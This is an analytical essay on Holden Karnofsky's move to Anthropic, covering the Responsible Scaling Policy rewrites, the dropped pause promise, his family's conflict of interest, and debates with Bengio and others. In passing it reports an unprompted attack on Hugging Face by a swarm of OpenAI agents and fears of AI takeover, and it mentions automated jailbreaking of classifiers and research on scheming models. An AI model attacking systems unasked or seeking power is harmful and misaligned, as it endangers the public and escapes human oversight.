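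In December 2024 Karnofsky had suggested judging companies by whether their revisions settled the questions that earlier versions left open. The largest open question in Anthropic's policy was ASL-4. Version 3.0 settled it by no longer trying to list future protections in advance, because Anthropic had come to think such lists were too rigid. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, since it promised good arguments but would itself judge whether they were good.

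### What had Anthropic promised?

Most of the anger was about the pause. As late as May 2025, Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe until it had protections that kept the risk acceptable. The policy had an escape clause in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traced how the clause expanded. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor recklessly heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version extended it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

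One commenter on Karnofsky's essay wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. The commenter had been pressing them about a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, which Anthropic had allegedly broken. The employees replied that the RSP was explicit and that people should hold the company to it. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause.

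Critics also doubted that the policy had ever been a commitment. One argued that if a company can rewrite its promise to pause whenever it no longer wants to, then pausing really depends on what its leaders want, and "that's not how commitments work". On this view, Anthropic should have called the policy an internal document that it published for transparency and could change at any time.

Karnofsky repeated that a unilateral pause had never been the goal, and pointed to the escape clauses in his earlier writing. His 2024 Carnegie paper contains one, but it comes after a definition of the commitments that sounds unconditional: "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". One critic was satisfied with Karnofsky's statements over the years and objected only to those of other employees.

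Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in the claims about broken promises, but was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what. The main example he had come across was a quote from Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had called RSPs "pauses done right", but Hubinger said critics were misreading it. Karnofsky also expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and said he would never have agreed that only its details would change. On whether the policy could be revised at will, he pointed out that this revision had taken a year of hard work.

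A year of internal argument protects the public from a hasty change, but the public still has no say in the decision. Karnofsky has said he wishes the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Anthropic could have corrected that impression sooner, but let it stand for most of the time he was trying to change the policy. Version 2.2, released in May 2025, three months after he began pushing for the rewrite, still opened with the promise not to train or deploy.

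Williams and Freund, who work at the AI policy institute GovAI, disliked the revision at first but warmed to it as they studied it. If Anthropic had reached a threshold without the required protections, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They thought the best option was to drop the promise in advance and explain why. They had never thought a pause likely, so they saw less of a loss in the revision than others did.

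They still worried that a report admitting high risk while defending a release would not warn the world as credibly as a pause would have. They also worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework". And if the problem was collective action, they thought that by Anthropic's own reasoning it should campaign harder for regulation. Asked why Anthropic hadn't at least waited until it needed the escape clause, Karnofsky said that waiting wouldn't obviously have been wrong, but that teams couldn't plan around achievable goals and unachievable requirements at the same time.

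### The policy in use

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers, which partly answers the complaint that Anthropic assesses itself. Version 3.4 loosened a requirement for internal openness. Anthropic must now share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff with regular clearance.

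Anthropic had the most trouble defining when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. In version 3.4, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, they give a ninefold gain together, and doubling the speed would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce much less progress. Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools merely kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

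Whether outside review is compulsory depends on this definition. Anthropic was already running pilot reviews in February 2026, and Karnofsky said the first Risk Report was undergoing one. In October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed METR's questions about Risk Report methodology among the current disputes over the company.

The Roadmap gives a better idea of whether Anthropic meets achievable goals. *Previous goals* (2026) archives the goals that Anthropic has completed, changed or dropped.

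| Goal set in February 2026 | Original deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done. Anthropic moved a follow-up deadline from May to September, then judged the work broadly complete |
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Done in March, with no new public goal |
| Publish proposals for AI policy | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
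| Check that Claude's training and behavior match its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than paid outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Done in October |

Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with the best human entries in its bounty program. The system won 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took a day or two for each, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

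The retirement of the other goal is less reassuring, because that goal was the one most directly about alignment. Anthropic tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks had found nothing that its existing reviews missed, which may be a good reason. But Anthropic removed the goal while it was still deciding what should replace it, and it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

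Anthropic (2026) added two policy goals to the Roadmap on 19 October. The first, due on 15 December, is a proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies. The second, due in January 2027, is a set of options for governments to control the speed of AI development, or an explanation of why Anthropic decided not to publish one.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In February a commenter had told Karnofsky that a company couldn't take political will as given, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, should say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky thought that stopping alone and raising an alarm would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its competitors. But he thought a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and had written a private document about what those might be.

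In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His first reason is in some tension with the October Roadmap, in which Anthropic still described fully automated or dramatically accelerated research as something that might arrive as soon as early 2027.

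Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step and had begun working with such evaluators by November. The other two depend on other companies and governments. Karnofsky had built the same division between company plans and industry recommendations into version 3.0, though the essays are Amodei's and Karnofsky may not agree with all of them. Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, whereas Karnofsky had favored a global pause that year.

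In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI development, and prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He believed AI could be built safely, and added in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not say what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

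## His conflict of interest, and other grantmakers who moved

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven co-founders. She previously worked at OpenAI, and through her he has had a financial interest in both companies. Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, is a former roommate of Karnofsky's, and Mathews and Goldman reported that the couple lived with him during their engagement. Karnofsky also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. When he began working on safety standards in 2023, he was proposing rules for companies whose success would make his family richer.

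### What he offered in 2023 and 2024

The day after Karnofsky announced his leave, a commenter writing as Ofer asked how he would handle his conflict of interest. Ofer worried that AI companies would write standards mostly to look helpful and avoid government intervention, and that a person with a stake in the companies might go along with this without noticing. Ofer expected such conflicts to influence people "mostly via biases and self-deception" rather than conscious reasoning.

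Being honest doesn't prevent that. Someone who would never knowingly weaken a policy for money can still find the arguments for weakening it unusually persuasive, and can sincerely say that money had nothing to do with it.

Karnofsky replied on 22 March 2023 that his wife had made a pledge, which wasn't legally binding, to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, but had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. He regularly disclosed the conflict at the start of meetings if he wasn't sure the other person knew. He said he might only advise on standards, with no formal powers, or might decide he couldn't work in the area at all. He also expected company employees, whose conflicts were more direct than his, to have plenty of influence on standards, and he didn't think anyone could exclude them.

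Less than two years later he was one of those employees. He broke no commitment by taking the job, because he had raised the limits only as possibilities. The pledge was more definite, but it only partly addresses the conflict of interest. It reduces what the family would keep, yet a couple who care about charity still have a reason to want the shares to rise, because they would have more to give away.

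Karnofsky's conflict of interest came up again in April 2024, when he gave his marriage as one reason to separate himself clearly from Open Philanthropy's grants (Karnofsky 2024, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*). Adam Scholl, a commenter, thought the conflict was more alarming in someone trying to influence national policy. He guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people in the world who would lose the most money in an AI pause, and asked whether Karnofsky was trying to turn the equity into cash.

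Karnofsky said his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate all of her shares. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company while married to its president, "equity or no". He is right that selling would not have made him neutral, but it would have made the family's wealth depend much less on how strictly governments regulate AI, which is what Scholl was asking about.

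He also pointed out that he had publicly favored a pause, and said that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it affected them at all. This is true of a global pause, which would probably cost his family a fortune. It fits less well with his later work on Anthropic's own policy, because the 2026 rewrite removed a promise that he thought could have stopped the company's development for years. He had opposed unilateral pauses before he joined, and he may be right about them. But that view suits his interests, and he helps to make Anthropic's policy, whereas a global pause isn't his decision. If he has the kind of bias Ofer described, it would therefore do the most damage in his work on the company's policy.

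### The conflict after he joined Anthropic

Karnofsky had said he would be highly transparent about the conflict, but he quietly took the job that deepened it. He updated his LinkedIn profile, and Mathews and Goldman's story followed in February 2025. That July, he discussed the choice at length on episode #226 of 80,000 Hours' careers podcast, whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy. The host, Rob Wiblin, put the Karnofsky family's stake in Anthropic at tens of millions of dollars, or conceivably hundreds of millions.

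That guess was probably low, and the shares have since become much more valuable. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in the month Karnofsky joined. When the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, each co-founder was worth about $20 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). If the 80% pledge still stands and nearly all of Daniela Amodei's fortune is Anthropic stock, she will give away around $16 billion and keep $4 billion. Open Philanthropy had directed a little over $4 billion in total by mid-2025. Karnofsky left the foundation partly to get away from the power that funders have over the people around them, but his household may end up with more of that power.

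The listing also weakens one of his 2024 reasons for keeping the shares. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds a single special share that has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. The founders' control therefore no longer seems to depend much on how many ordinary shares each of them holds, so selling those shares would have less effect on who runs Anthropic.

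Daniela Amodei also chairs Anthropic's board, which must approve some of the Risk Reports required by the policy her husband works on. Selling every share would not remove this part of the conflict. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, is a second check on those reports and elects a majority of the directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

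Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether money might distort his judgment. Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate" and said people shouldn't trust him. He believed he had never cared much about money, but did not expect anyone to take his word for it. He wanted people to consider what he might know, how his views might be distorted, and whether his arguments made sense. He thought financial incentives were important but not unique, because most people have an ideology or a personal agenda.

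Wiblin replied that outsiders often lack the information to judge the arguments. Karnofsky agreed and said that this was just the way of the world. That lack of information seriously limits his defense. Disclosure works well for an essay whose reasoning is all on the page, but less well for a claim about what a model can do or what executives say in private, because readers then have to trust the person with the conflict about the evidence too.

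### Why he chose a company

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a nonprofit usually can't match an AI company's models but can offer neutrality, and that people would rightly not see him as neutral wherever he worked, because of his conflict of interest. He reasoned that he would have the main disadvantages of working at Anthropic even if he worked elsewhere, so he might as well have the advantages too.

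This is a reasonable argument for choosing Anthropic over a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies. It doesn't rule out the other option he had mentioned in 2023, working on something where the conflict matters less.

He also thought there were ways to reduce risk that only a competitive frontier company could use. The first is to make safety measures cheap. He compared this to solar power, which needed a lot of research money before it could compete with coal. A company can do the hard early work on a measure such as Anthropic's jailbreak defenses and fix whatever breaks, so that competitors can afford to copy it. Second, if talented people prefer a responsible company, its rivals have to become more responsible to recruit them. Finally, a company with powerful and popular models can tell the world how they behave and how people use them, whatever its competitors do.

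Karnofsky had been unsure that a company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first. By 2025 he thought Anthropic was managing it, partly because many of its best people had joined to do safety work. He warned that this might not last. When Wiblin suggested that competition might eventually take up nearly all of the company's resources, Karnofsky called this "a very strong possibility".

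His favorite precedent was a set of campaigns, funded by Open Philanthropy, that asked grocers and fast-food companies to sell only cage-free eggs. Companies often agreed once a few protesters turned up, and by his estimate they kept perhaps half of the pledges or more. He considered this Open Philanthropy's most successful program and concluded that companies are much easier to change than laws, provided the change is cheap. But the people who won those pledges worked for advocacy groups, not the companies, and advocates also helped design the standards. The example therefore supports trying to change companies, but it is little evidence about whether to do so from inside.

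Karnofsky's own work on Responsible Scaling Policies in 2023, which he did from outside the industry, points the same way.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people think it is simply wrong to work at a company that is racing to build more powerful AI. Karnofsky thinks they have misread the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to.

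Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. Each values racing while the other slows at 3, both slowing at 2, both racing at 1, and slowing while the other races at 0. Each company does one point better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 when they could both have had 2. Karnofsky accepts that a company that races in this situation is part of the problem, like someone who litters when everyone would prefer a clean street.

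He thinks many of the companies have different scores. Leaders who don't believe in the danger, or don't mind it, might score both companies racing at 2 and both slowing at 1. They would turn down an agreement to slow even if they were certain that everyone else would keep it. If Anthropic dropped out, he expects they would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and could recruit more easily. He compared this to being in the wilderness with tigers, where a person who fights back isn't betraying them.

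Some decision theorists would say Karnofsky should consider what happens if everyone who reasons like him makes the same choice. He thought this hardly changed the answer. If everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly, and on its own he would welcome that delay. But the people who remained would get most of the investment and much of the talent, and he thought the overall effect would be bad.

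Wiblin suggested that the dilemma might have been real around 2019, when the few leading companies were run by people who worried about the technology. Karnofsky partly agreed, but thought a delay would have been worth less then because people weren't doing much with the time. Wiblin also wondered whether the leaders were still worried and hiding it. Karnofsky said that wasn't his understanding, and that he was fairly well placed to know what the big players said in different settings. He said he would be embarrassed if everyone turned out to secretly want to slow down, and especially surprised if that were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China.

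Fourteen months later, some chief executives of frontier AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic's position also looks much like the first set of scores. Mowshowitz took its securities filing to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would pace its development only if the whole industry did. Even in the policy rewrite that Karnofsky led, the stated reason for the main change was that the problem is one of collective action.

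Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late summer 2026, described the same dilemma in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He wrote that many safety researchers feel they can either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. He thought competition made every frontier company underinvest in safety.

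This counts against Karnofsky's claim, but doesn't refute it. He had said that people who privately told others they wished to slow down might not mean it, and people might not mean it in a public speech either. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma and a company that only wants to sound responsible would both call for a slowdown and keep racing. A binding agreement with inspections would distinguish them, but nobody has yet offered the companies one to sign.

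His practical conclusion is more defensible than his description. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, one that slows down alone still gets the worst outcome, so Anthropic could still have good reasons not to. But an agreement to slow down would be worth much more effort than it would be among companies that actually want to race. A rival that would accept a fair agreement is also not much like a tiger, which changes the ethical comparison.

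### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked safety-minded employees to reject this way of thinking. On 8 October 2026, he wrote that anyone who truly prioritizes safety should leave the frontier AI companies (Bengio 2026). He granted that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack, and said he wasn't condemning those who stayed. But he thought safety work inside the companies was failing to slow a dangerous race, because it sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model.

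Bengio compared the AI race to the American plan in 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, which he said failed because neither side would leave the race first. He also rejected the argument that each company must win because only it would use AI morally. He noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei had given speeches at the UN Security Council very similar to his own, and said they weren't acting like leaders who believed they had a choice.

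In Karnofsky's thought experiment, the people who leave stay away from AI companies, and the main effect is that capabilities work loses talent and slows a little. Bengio wants them to build safer AI elsewhere, and he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to do this. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He was also recruiting, so he had an interest in the answer. Whether he is right depends largely on whether LawZero can produce something that the companies or governments will use, and it is too early to tell.

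Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that when a company's safety staff leave, the company tends to move people from capabilities work to replace them. He meant this as a warning against joining a company one distrusts, since a new safety hire may free somebody else to build more powerful models. But it also helps Bengio's case, because it means that resignations could take some people off capabilities work. The replacements would presumably know and care less about safety, so the net effect is unclear.

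Karnofsky and Bengio also disagree about how much danger should make someone leave. Karnofsky said that if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to be part of it. If the AI only might be dangerous, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve politically. Bengio thinks no risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

Bengio also offered himself as an example of what Ofer had warned about. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue. Because love of the work was enough to bias him, his example supports Karnofsky's view that money is only one source of bias among several, but it also makes Karnofsky's indifference to money less reassuring.

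### Carlsmith and Cotra

Joe Carlsmith followed Karnofsky from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. He had worked mainly as a researcher rather than a grantmaker, and led a team that examined the beliefs about AI behind the foundation's spending. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled a summary of what the team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." His own reports covered the computing power of the human brain and the danger of AI systems that seek power or scheme against people.

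Carlsmith was leaving to help design Claude's character and the written principles that describe how it should behave. Karnofsky had listed this among the most promising kinds of work at an AI company, because models may one day do most of the world's intellectual labor. Carlsmith's move illustrates Karnofsky's case for working at AI companies better than Karnofsky's own move does, because outsiders can draft a safety policy, as Karnofsky did in 2023, but Anthropic decides how Claude is trained.

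Carlsmith also left a team whose main goals included making its reasoning clear enough that a thoughtful person who didn't trust Open Philanthropy's staff could either be persuaded or show them where they were wrong. The team's model was GiveWell's public reports on charities. Karnofsky asks people to judge him by the same standard, which is hard to meet at a company that keeps much of its evidence confidential. Carlsmith showed his announcement to the communications staff of both organisations before he published it, though he said he spoke only for himself.

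Ajeya Cotra, who had publicly supported Karnofsky's move in 2023, joined METR. At Open Philanthropy she had written an influential report on when transformative AI might arrive and another on how AI systems might take over. METR needs to be independent of AI companies, and Karnofsky thought he could never offer that independence.

Benton, who was also on his way to METR, made the case for that kind of work. He argued that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that politicians were unlikely to restrain what they couldn't see. Karnofsky's third reason for working at a company was that it can inform the world about its models. Benton's answer was that outsiders need to be able to check. The two kinds of work depend on each other, since evaluators need access that companies control, and a company's reports are more credible if an independent evaluator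 has examined them.

### His advice to others

In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky said many organisations besides Anthropic were doing excellent work on AI safety, and he has never told everyone to follow him there. He thinks that when someone has several options that could each plausibly be the best, estimates of each option's impact are too noisy to help much, and the person should choose the job where they expect to thrive. He worried about people who force themselves into jobs they hate because the jobs seem important in theory. He no longer thought the field mainly needed founders, because there were now plenty of good organisations to join.

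He thought that out of every ten talented, safety-focused people choosing between AI companies, eight or nine should go to the most responsible company they could find, so that being responsible would help a company recruit. One or two might go to a company with less safety work and more to fix, though he thought people who had tried this were often disappointed.

His own path fits some of this. He had said in 2023 that running one organisation indefinitely didn't suit him, and after founding two he took a job under a manager at an existing company. But most people who take his advice can choose freely between companies and independent groups, and he couldn't. Personal fit is also a less reliable guide for him than for them. People can usually take their excitement about an organisation as a sign that they would do well there. But Karnofsky's family helps to run the company he joined and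 owns billions of dollars of its shares, and he can't easily tell how much of his enthusiasm comes from that.
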